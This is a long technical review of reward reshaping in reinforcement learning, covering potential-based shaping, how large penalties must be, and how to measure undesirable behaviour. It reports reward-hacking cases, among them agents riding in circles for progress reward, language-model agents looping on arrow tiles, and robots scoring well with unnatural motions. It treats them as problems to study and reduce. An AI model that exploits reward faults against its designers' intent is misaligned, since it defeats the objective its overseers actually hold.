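# Reward reshaping to reduce undesirable behaviour in reinforcement learning

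## What does it mean to reshape a reward, and why do it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which can include behaviour the designers would reject, such as a robot damaging something on the way to its goal. Reward reshaping means adding to, subtracting from or scaling the reward to change what the program learns to do. Researchers have long used it to speed up learning, and they also use it to make a program misbehave less while still doing its task.

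### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is the *agent*, and the world it acts in is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy more generally as a probability for each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. The learning algorithm looks for a policy with the highest possible average return.

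In many settings, later rewards count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates reward design with an agent on a grid that gets 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move that doesn't reach it.

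A delivery robot with much the same reward gets 10 for arriving at a front door and loses 1 for every step, including the last. The direct route takes four steps, one of which lies in a flowerbed, so its undiscounted return is 10 − 4 = 6. The route round the flowerbed takes eight steps and returns 10 − 8 = 2. A robot that learns well therefore drives through the flowerbed. It would do the same with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, where the returns are about 3.9 and −0.9.

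### The intended objective and the original reward

The designers' *intended objective* was to get the parcel to the door and keep the flowers intact. The *original reward*, the function they wrote before any reshaping, covers only the parcel and the time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends treating a reward function in practice as a proxy for the true objective. Optimising a proxy tends to help the true objective at first, then harm it once the correlation between the two breaks down.

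Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built this separation into a set of small test environments. Each has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that encodes what the designers want. In one, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The observed reward ignores the box, while the performance function subtracts 10 for leaving it there. Outside a test environment, nobody has written down the performance function, and it is only implicit in the behaviour the designers hope for.

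Informally, *reward hacking* means earning high reward by exploiting a fault in the reward, against the intended objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes such solutions as valid in some literal sense but not what the designer meant. The flowerbed example is mild because the parcel still arrives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, where scripted movements such as hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place scored about as well on the walking and crawling rewards as the best learned policies.

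### Two ways to change the reward

*On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) defines reward reshaping as replacing the reward r with r + f, where f comes from an outside expert rather than the environment. For the robot, f could be −5 on any step into the flowerbed and 0 everywhere else.

In their own experiments, they scale the reward instead. When a step counts as undesirable, they multiply a positive reward by a number between 0 and 1, or divide a negative reward by the same number, which lowers the reward in either case. With a multiplier of 0.1, the robot's reward for stepping into the flowerbed drops from -1 to -10.

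| Route | Steps | Steps in the bed | Original return | Return with f = −5 | Return with multiplier 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the flowerbed | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | −3 |
| Round the flowerbed | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Either change makes the detour the better route. With scaling, unlike addition, the size of the penalty depends on the flagged step's original reward, so a step with a reward of zero receives no penalty.

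The literature mostly calls this *reward shaping*, a term that Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, traces to animal training, where supplemental rewards make a task easier to learn. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term only for additions to the task reward, while *ARMS* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, also includes replacing the reward. The purpose of shaping matters more than these differences in definition. Someone who wants faster learning usually wants to leave the best policy unchanged, and potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a function of the state, guarantees this under certain conditions. Someone who wants to reduce an undesirable behaviour, like the owner of the flowerbed, needs the best policy to change.

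Added terms can also introduce new faults. Bahrpeyma recounts a well-known bicycle experiment in which an agent rewarded for progress learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards without ever reaching its goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each shaping term is one more thing for the policy to exploit.

### Why designers cannot simply write a better reward

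Designers can easily protect a single flowerbed by accounting for the flowers in the reward, but driving is harder. According to Knox and colleagues, a reward for an autonomous car might have to weigh progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, other drivers and the climate. Designers have to combine all of these into one number, and the people affected would weigh them differently from region to region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one such reward function serves those people better than another.

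Designers often write a rule of thumb instead. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded or penalised such heuristics, for instance with a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty applies both to a pointless lane change and to one that gives an erratic pedestrian more room, although a person watching can tell them apart. Knox and colleagues therefore repeat the textbook advice to reward outcomes and leave the means to the agent. By that standard, a penalty for crushed flowers is sound because it adds an outcome that the reward had left out, whereas a penalty for steering left near the garden gate is a guess about how to drive. Even a reward that works in testing may fail later because, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), designers think of particular training scenarios and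 the agent will meet others.

Recognising bad behaviour is much easier than describing it, because an engineer can reject an action in a given state without stating a general rule. Carmel and Katz study Aurora, a congestion controller that decides how fast to send data into a computer network. Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate even when latency is low and almost no data is lost. They ask an expert only to mark such state-action pairs, then train a classifier on those labels to judge new pairs. In their experiment, however, they found Aurora's bad pairs with a numerical threshold on recent network readings, so they had a usable rule from the start and an easier problem than the one that motivates the method.

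Some goals cannot be expressed as a per-step reward. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) considers an agent that should maximise its chance of never entering a bad state. A fixed penalty per entry makes the agent minimise the expected number of entries instead. Suppose robot A enters a flowerbed once on every delivery, while robot B stays out on nine deliveries in ten and enters twenty times on the tenth. B averages two entries per delivery and A averages one, so the penalty favours A, even though only B ever completes a delivery without entering the flowerbed. *Tiered Reward* (2022) likewise notes that a reward based only on states and actions cannot convey some policies.

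Part of this obstacle is the need for memory. Penalising only the first entry in each delivery would fix the example, but the reward would then depend on what happened earlier in the episode. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an equivalent reward always exists in terms of the agent's actions and observations, but it often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice.

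People also can't always recognise undesirable behaviour by watching it. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched recordings of trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The study is small, and agreement depended on the task; for the humanoid robots, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale. Contact force is also hard to see on video. A simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

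### Rewarded and unrewarded misbehaviour

The robot drives through the flowers because that route earns more. This is *rewarded misbehaviour*: undesirable behaviour that raises the agent's return under the original reward. Removing it must therefore lower that return. A robot that stays out of the flowerbed can earn at most 2 under the original reward, whatever penalty or learning algorithm is used. That is 4 points less than it earns by driving through the flowers, because the original reward counts only deliveries and time.

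A half-trained robot might instead go round the flowerbed but drive into it and back out on the way. This adds two steps, making ten in all, and the robot's return is 0. This is *unrewarded misbehaviour*, which lowers return under the original reward and persists because learning was imperfect. A penalty for entering the bed strengthens the signal against a move that the original reward already discouraged. If the robot learns to avoid the bed, its return rises from 0 to 2, the flowers stay intact and deliveries are faster.

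Leike and colleagues classify environments in a similar way. They call the problem one of specification when the observed reward differs from the hidden performance function, and one of robustness when the two are identical but the agent still falls short. These categories match the two kinds of misbehaviour only loosely, since an agent can also make ordinary mistakes in an environment with a faulty reward.

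Carmel and Katz mostly studied misbehaviour that earned the agent no reward. In their traffic simulation, the agent controlling a junction sometimes gave the green light to empty lanes while cars queued in others. Retraining with a penalty cut the share of such actions by about 89%. It also raised the agent's reward, which Carmel and Katz call unsurprising because the behaviour worked against the agent's goal. In Aurora, the share of undesirable actions fell by around 60%, and the reward held steady or improved.

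The result was different in Snake, the game in which a growing snake eats apples. The unwanted behaviour, turning away from an apple with no obstacle nearby, fell by around 93%, and the average reward fell by about 1.5%. These turns look like mistakes, because moving away from an apple immediately loses a point in this version of the game. Some of them may have helped the snake survive, or the penalty may have disrupted learning; Carmel and Katz attribute the loss to penalising too harshly. The loss is small either way, and none of the three cases tests a penalty on behaviour that gives as large an advantage as the flowerbed does.

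How misbehaviour looks is a poor guide to whether the reward encourages it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in text versions of the gridworlds. One of these, Boat Race, gives reward for arrow tiles along a circuit. GPT-5-mini fell into repeatedly stepping onto a single arrow and straight back off instead of completing laps, which the paper presents as reward hacking. Yet Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps as intended, averaged 24.07 in observed reward against 9.43 for GPT-5-mini. The averages include steps taken before any loop began, but they give no sign that looping earned more than completing laps. On that evidence, the looping seems closer to unrewarded misbehaviour, and better learning might remove it without any change to the reward.

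### What a study has to measure

A study of reward reshaping has to report how often the undesirable behaviour occurs and how well the agent performs its task, using a measure of performance other than the reshaped reward.

Carmel and Katz measure frequency as the share of undesirable actions among all actions. This share can fall even when the agent does the same damage. The robot on its four-step route spends 25% of its steps in the flowerbed. If it took four extra steps outside the bed before arriving, the share would drop to 12.5%, but it would crush the same flowers. Counting undesirable actions per delivery avoids this problem.

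The criteria used to check behaviour should also stay separate from the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reports a study in which 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for simulated driving. It judged the resulting behaviour against seven criteria, including collisions and leaving the track, and deliberately kept those criteria out of the reward. If the agent had trained on them, a low count of violations might have shown only that it had learned to pass those particular tests.

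If an evaluation measured only how often the undesirable behaviour occurs, a robot that never leaves the depot would get a perfect score, so task performance must be measured too. The reshaped reward cannot measure it. With a penalty of 5, a robot that switches from the direct route to the detour raises its reshaped return from 1 to 2, but its original return falls from 6 to 2. A study that reported only the reshaped return would show an improvement even though the original return had fallen. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true return and the shaped return separately. Bahrpeyma asks for the task reward to be reported throughout training and, where a method replaces the reward, for an independent criterion such as held-out human judgement.

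The original return is also an incomplete measure, because it favoured the flowerbed in the first place. It shows how much return a penalty loses, but not what the designers gained. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that larger models earned more of the reward they trained on and less of the true reward, which sometimes dropped suddenly. Çağatan and Zhao report that training smaller language models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden one. A study therefore also needs a measure closer to the intended objective, where one exists.

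Researchers using such measures still need to look at the behaviour itself. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent accepts interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden score of 41.27, about the highest possible, because it wrongly treated the interruption tile as an object to collect. A benchmark's official reward can be as faulty as any other. Of the 67 learned policies for humanoid walking and crawling in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine scored above 75% of the reference score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

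## Which changes to a reward alter what the agent learns to do?

Designers may want to change the best policy, as with a penalty on the flowerbed, or only to speed up learning. In both cases they need to know which additions to the reward change the best policy. It's easy to change it by accident, as the bicycle experiment showed in the 1990s.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, as quoted in Klassen's seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost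 nothing on the way back.

Klassen illustrates the fault with an example. A bicycle loses 1 for every step and gets 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that repeats this for long enough earns more than the 100 at the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a similar risk in football, where an agent rewarded for touching the ball might touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

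In Klassen's example, subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back fixes the problem. The round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

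F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and the reverse also holds.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

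[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the agent acts. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero at the end of an episode if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the environment is partly random, the cancellation happens in every possible episode and therefore also in the average. Klassen points out that the result covers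 good policies as well as the best ones, since a policy whose return is 1 point below the best is still 1 point below it after shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. An added reward without this form may then make a suboptimal policy look best. Bahrpeyma states that only potential-based additions and certain rescalings of the reward preserve the optimal policies whatever the transitions and original rewards are. A different addition may still be harmless in a given environment.

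### The robot with a potential

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot set Φ = −100 in the flowerbed and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the robot loses 100 when it drives into the bed and gets 100 back when it drives out. The short route still returns 6 and the detour 2, so the robot should still drive over the flowers. Both returns would be the same if Φ were −1,000,000 in the flowerbed.

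With γ = 0.9, driving in earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−100) − 0 = −90. Driving out on the next step earns 100, which is worth 90 when discounted by one step, so the two cancel again. If the robot parks in the flowerbed instead, it receives 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10 on every step it stays there. Over an unlimited stay, these discounted rewards also add up to 90 and cancel the loss from driving in. Bahrpeyma therefore rejects the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

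A plain penalty for driving into the bed is not given back when the robot leaves. No potential can produce such a penalty, because without discounting, the extra rewards from a potential must add up to zero around any loop of states, whereas a trip into the bed and back out would incur the full penalty. A penalty above 4 makes the detour the better route. A penalty of 3 leaves the robot's best route in this garden unchanged even though it is not potential-based, and the necessity result does not rule this out.

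| Change to the robot's reward | Return over the flowerbed | Return round the flowerbed | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | Over |
| Double every reward | 12 | 4 | Over |
| Potential of −100 in the bed | 6 | 2 | Over |
| Penalty of 3 for entering the bed | 3 | 2 | Over |
| Penalty of 5 for entering the bed | 1 | 2 | Round |
| Bonus of 2 on every step | 14 | 18 | Round |

The bonus in the last row is the same at every step, so it rewards the robot for taking longer, and a robot that never arrived would collect even more. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy in tasks that end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) raises the same problem for shaping rewards written by language models. The rewards generated in that paper do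 not follow the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, and bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes.

### Where the episode ends

Whether the theorem holds depends on the potentials the designer assigns to final states. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the final step is worth 100 + 10γ in the first case and 1,000γ in the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. The solution is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue beyond it.

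Setting the final potential to zero matters when damage is permanent. In the gridworld where an agent can push a box permanently into a corner, a designer might give a potential of −10 to every state in which the box is stuck. Without discounting, the agent loses 10 when it pushes the box into the corner and gets 10 back when the episode ends, even though the box is still stuck. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent never gets the 10 back, so it is penalised for ending the episode with the box stuck. The designer may want that penalty, but the theorem no longer applies.

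If the potential is not set to zero at the end of an episode, a term is left over in the return, but discounting makes it small in long episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation, considers episodes of up to 324 steps. With its discount factor of 0.99, the term left over at the time limit is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### What a potential can and cannot remove

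If the best policy under the original reward misbehaves, it remains the best policy after any potential-based addition, and it outperforms well-behaved policies by the same margin. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot remove rewarded misbehaviour from an agent that learns the task fully.

Potential-based shaping is more useful against faults that other additions to the reward have introduced. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied bonuses that encourage an agent to explore, which can distract it from the task as the progress reward distracted the bicycle agent. They converted these bonuses into a potential-based form and tested them in two small grid environments, DoorKey and Cliff Walking. The conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

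The optimal policy already avoids unrewarded misbehaviour, so the agent only has to learn that policy. If there were no way through the flowerbed to the door, driving into it would only waste time. A low potential there would give the robot an early, strong signal to stay out, consistent with the original reward. Whether this helps in practice depends on how the potential affects learning, which the theorem does not cover. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

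### What happens before learning is complete

Many learning algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives potential-based rewards, while the other instead starts with its Q-values in each state raised by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if, as in most methods, those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. A potential is therefore equivalent to a set of starting estimates, which experience can later correct.

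In the original garden, the potential of −100 makes the robot start with an estimate 100 points lower for every action in the flowerbed. Suppose that each visit moves an estimate one tenth of the way to its new target, the bed is the second step of the short route, and the other estimates are already correct. The true value of driving on from the bed to the door is 8, and the estimate has to exceed 4 before the short route looks better than the detour. This takes 7 visits if the estimate starts at 0 and 32 if it starts at −100, and a robot that avoids the bed makes those visits only when it explores. Someone who stopped the training early could conclude that the potential had taught the robot to avoid the flowerbed, although with longer training it would drive through the flowers again.

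Low starting estimates can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal. The time needed to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if Q-values start below their true values, but it grows only polynomially if they start above them and the environment is deterministic.

A potential can even steer an inexperienced agent towards danger. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example where the potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 in extra reward, while stepping into lava earns 0.5 because the agent dies, the episode ends and the potential jumps to zero. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted total from shaping, so they differ only in task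 reward. But an agent that has barely begun to learn responds mostly to the immediate reward, which is higher for stepping into the lava.

### Shifting the potential

Müller and Kudenko asked how a designer can make a potential more helpful without changing which states it favours. They considered the first update in Q-learning, when every Q-value still equals the same starting value Q₀. The estimate for an action rises if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. The shaped reward should therefore be above this threshold for steps to a higher potential and below it for other steps.

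The original reward can prevent a shaping reward from steering the agent toward good steps. If every step has a reward of −1 and the initial value estimate Q₀ is 0, a small shaping reward for a good step does not offset the penalty, so good and bad steps both lower their estimates. Müller and Kudenko proved that adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state, where γ is the discount factor, shifts the reward for each ordinary step by b. With a usual step reward of r, choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r removes the influence of both r and Q₀ on those steps. Multiplying the potential by a larger number cannot do this in general, because the final steps limit how large the multiplier can usefully be.

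Terminal states also limit the shift because their potential must stay at zero. The constant therefore does not cancel at the final step, and it adds Q₀ − r/(1 − γ) to the reward for ending the episode. With a step reward of −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, the agent receives an extra 20 for ending the episode, whether or not it has reached its goal.

The first test of the shift used a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The potential was based on the exact number of steps to the goal, so it gave perfect advice. In the version that rewarded only arrival, Q-values started at −1, 0 or 1, and for each starting value only the shift that the theory recommends led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps. In the version with a cost of 1 per step, again only one shift could succeed, but the five runs varied widely. In some, the agent learned very quickly. In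 others, it got stuck moving back and forth into a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, because of the large reward for ending.

The other two tests used a neural network to estimate the Q-values, with ten training runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps the pole up. The potential was higher when the pole was more upright. With shifts of zero or below, the agent learned faster and reached a better policy than without shaping, but with any positive shift it scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 per step. The potential was higher when the car moved faster. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies.

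Both results fit the theory, although the problems are small and standard, and Müller and Kudenko measured task performance, not misbehaviour. Shifting the potential changes neither the optimal policy nor which states the potential favours, yet in Cart Pole the wrong shift left the agent almost unable to do its task. The same could happen to anyone who uses this method to reduce misbehaviour.

### Could a potential replace a learned penalty?

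Carmel and Katz, whose classifier flags undesirable actions during training, suggest that their method could use a potential-based term instead of the multiplier. They call their choice of reshaping function "quite arbitrary", but it is decisive when misbehaviour earns reward, because their multiplier can make the detour the robot's best route and no potential-based term can.

The suggestion is more plausible for unrewarded misbehaviour, such as giving green lights to empty lanes. A well-chosen potential might have reduced this by improving learning. In Snake, a fully trained agent would still turn away from apples whenever that raised its return. Carmel and Katz sketch the idea but do not test it.

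There is also a technical obstacle, because their classifier flags an action in a state, while an ordinary potential depends only on the state. For Aurora, the congestion controller, lowering the sending rate on a clear network is a mistake, but raising it in the same state may be right, and Φ(s) is the same for both actions. One extension lets the potential depend on the action too, so that the extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. If a flagged action has a potential of −100, the second term adds 100 to the agent's reward when it takes that action. The matching loss is added to the reward for the previous step, whose action the agent has already chosen.

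An agent that picked the action with the highest shaped Q-value would therefore favour the flagged actions. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the optimal policy for the original reward can still be recovered from the shaped Q-values if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions. The agent then chooses as it would have without shaping, so it still takes a flagged action when that action is best under the original reward.

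*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a proposal by Harutyunyan to convert any bounded reward an expert supplies, which could include a classifier's penalties, into potential-based shaping. The potential is learned and changes during training, so the designer would not have to find a suitable one by hand. But the conversion is meant to keep the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and if it does, any misbehaviour that is optimal under the original reward remains optimal.

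## How large must a penalty be?

In the garden with the flowerbed, the penalty for entering the bed must exceed 4, because the direct route earns 4 more than the detour. The designer can work this out by hand because the robot has only two sensible routes. For larger environments, researchers have looked for formulas that give a sufficient penalty and ways to let the agent estimate one during training.

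### Two errors

A penalty below 4 saves no flowers once the robot has finished learning, because driving through the bed still pays.

Penalties of 5 and 5,000 both make the detour the best route if the robot can reliably avoid the flower bed, but the difference between them matters if it can't. Suppose that on wet ground the robot skids into the bed on half of its detours, without losing time, and that an episode stops after 20 steps if it never leaves the depot. With a penalty of P, the direct route returns 6 − P, the detour returns 2 − P/2 on average, and staying in the depot returns −20. The detour is best only if P is between 8 and 44, because the robot does better by driving straight through the flowers when P is lower and by staying in the depot, delivering no parcels, when P is higher.

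A large penalty can slow learning without changing the best policy. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) write that too small a penalty can produce agents that reach unsafe states, while too large a penalty lengthens training. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), methods that reduce unsafe behaviour during training often make agents overestimate the risk of failure. The agents then explore too little and perform worse at the task.

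### A bound based on how soon danger arrives

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a sufficient penalty for environments without randomness. An engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop. The derivation assumes that an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within H steps.

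An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses P on every later step. Let rₘᵢₙ and rₘₐₓ be the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect rₘₐₓ for H steps before the penalty begins, so its discounted return is at most

[rₘₐₓ(1 − γᴴ) − Pγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, it can stay safe for ever and collect at least rₘᵢₙ on every step, which returns rₘᵢₙ/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

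P > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/γᴴ − rₘₐₓ.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 per step if the agent would reach an unsafe state within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the penalty is discounted more and the agent collects rewards on the way. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever after entering the unsafe state, so an equivalent single penalty on entry is 100 times as large, or about 10.6 and 173.

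The bound is conservative because it compares the best possible path into danger with the worst possible safe path. A much smaller penalty may be enough for a particular task. The bound also depends on H, which the designer usually has to guess. A designer who assumes H is 10 steps when it is actually 100 may choose a penalty 16 times smaller than the bound.

Thomas and colleagues built the penalty into an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, simulates short sequences of steps and recalculates P from the rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots that earned reward by moving forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to avoid touching the ground with its head. With H = 10 and five training runs per robot, the algorithm matched or beat the returns of four methods that don't learn a model, with a fraction of their safety violations. Without the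 penalty, the same algorithm learned about as quickly but committed more violations. This comparison is better evidence for the penalty because nothing else in the method changed.

They also fixed P at several values by hand. Larger penalties substantially reduced violations during training but slowed the growth in reward. The theoretical version of their algorithm uses the worst outcome its models predict. In practice they used an average, because they found it worked better and thought the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

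Choosing a large enough penalty is harder when outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension for this case, in which an action counts as safe if the agent can keep its chance of disaster below some level. But a safe action may still lead to disaster with a probability close to that level, and their assumptions don't guarantee that an unsafe action will soon lead to disaster with a higher probability. Raising the penalty can therefore lower the worst-case return of the safe action at least as fast as the best-case return of the unsafe one. With rewards from 0 to 1, no penalty satisfies their inequalities.

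### Charging for predicted risk

An agent can receive a penalty before it reaches an unsafe state if a model predicts the danger. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to estimate the probability that an action in a state leads to an unsafe state. They multiply this probability by a penalty weight, λ, and subtract the result from the reward.

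Their bound assumes that the predicted risk rises linearly over the H steps of a path that ends in an unsafe state. The agent enters what they call an unsafe region when the risk passes a threshold η (eta), after T steps. The proof ignores the penalty before that point and counts at least λη on each step afterwards. For the whole path to earn less than the worst safe path of the same length,

λ > (1 − γᴴ)(rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) / [ηγᵀ(1 − γᴴ⁻ᵀ)].

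With their threshold of 0.9 and a starting risk of zero, T is 0.9H. For the same rewards and discount factor as before, λ must exceed about 11.6 when H = 10 and 18.2 when H = 100. The total penalty is similar under both bounds because, although these weights seem far larger than the penalties of Thomas and colleagues, the agent incurs them on only the last tenth of the path.

| Bound | Steps to danger | Minimum penalty or weight | When the agent pays | Total charge, valued at the first payment |
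|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 10 | 0.11 | Every step after entering the unsafe state | 10.6 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 100 | 1.73 | Every step after entering the unsafe state | 173 |
| Zhang and Guo | 10 | 11.6 | The last step before danger | 10.5 |
| Zhang and Guo | 100 | 18.2 | The last 10 steps before danger | 157 |

The proof compares a penalised unsafe path with an unpenalised safe one. A real classifier will raise some false alarms, which lower the return of safe paths too, so the bound may not be sufficient in practice. The assumption that risk rises linearly is also doubtful for a car, where risk can jump when stopping becomes impossible.

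Zhang and Guo's algorithm raises λ whenever a newly observed failure implies a higher bound. They tested it on the same four types of robot, with three runs each. It achieved high returns with few violations, and did slightly worse than Thomas and colleagues' algorithm on two robots and better on the other two. Because Zhang and Guo's algorithm also stops an episode as soon as the predicted risk exceeds the threshold, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

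### One penalty for every task in an environment

In *ROSARL* (reward-only safe reinforcement learning), Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that works for any task rewards within known limits. Each episode ends in either a safe goal state or an unsafe state, and rewards are not discounted. A policy counts as safe if, from every starting state, no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state, so even a safe policy will sometimes fail in a slippery environment.

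They replace the reward for entering an unsafe state with the *Minmax penalty*,

min{Rₘᵢₙ, (Rₘᵢₙ − Rₘₐₓ)D/C},

where Rₘᵢₙ and Rₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest task rewards. D is the *diameter* of the environment, the longest average time to the end of an episode from any state under any policy that is certain to finish. C is the *controllability*. To find it, one compares two policies in the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and takes the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The comparison has to leave out pairs that are equally safe everywhere, or two safe routes to the same goal would make C zero.

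In the garden on a wet day, the direct route earns 4 more than the detour, but the detour reduces the chance of entering the bed by only 0.5, so the penalty has to exceed 4/0.5 = 8. In the Minmax formula, (Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ)D corresponds to the largest possible gain from taking a risk, and C is the smallest possible reduction in the chance of disaster.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the required penalty with a chain of four states. From the start, a cautious action leads to a middle state and then to the goal, while a risky action leads straight to the unsafe state. Every step gives a reward of −1. An agent that never slips receives a total of −2 by reaching the goal and −1 by entering the unsafe state, so entering the unsafe state is optimal. Reaching the goal becomes optimal only when the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. The formula also gives −2, since D = 2 and C =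 1.

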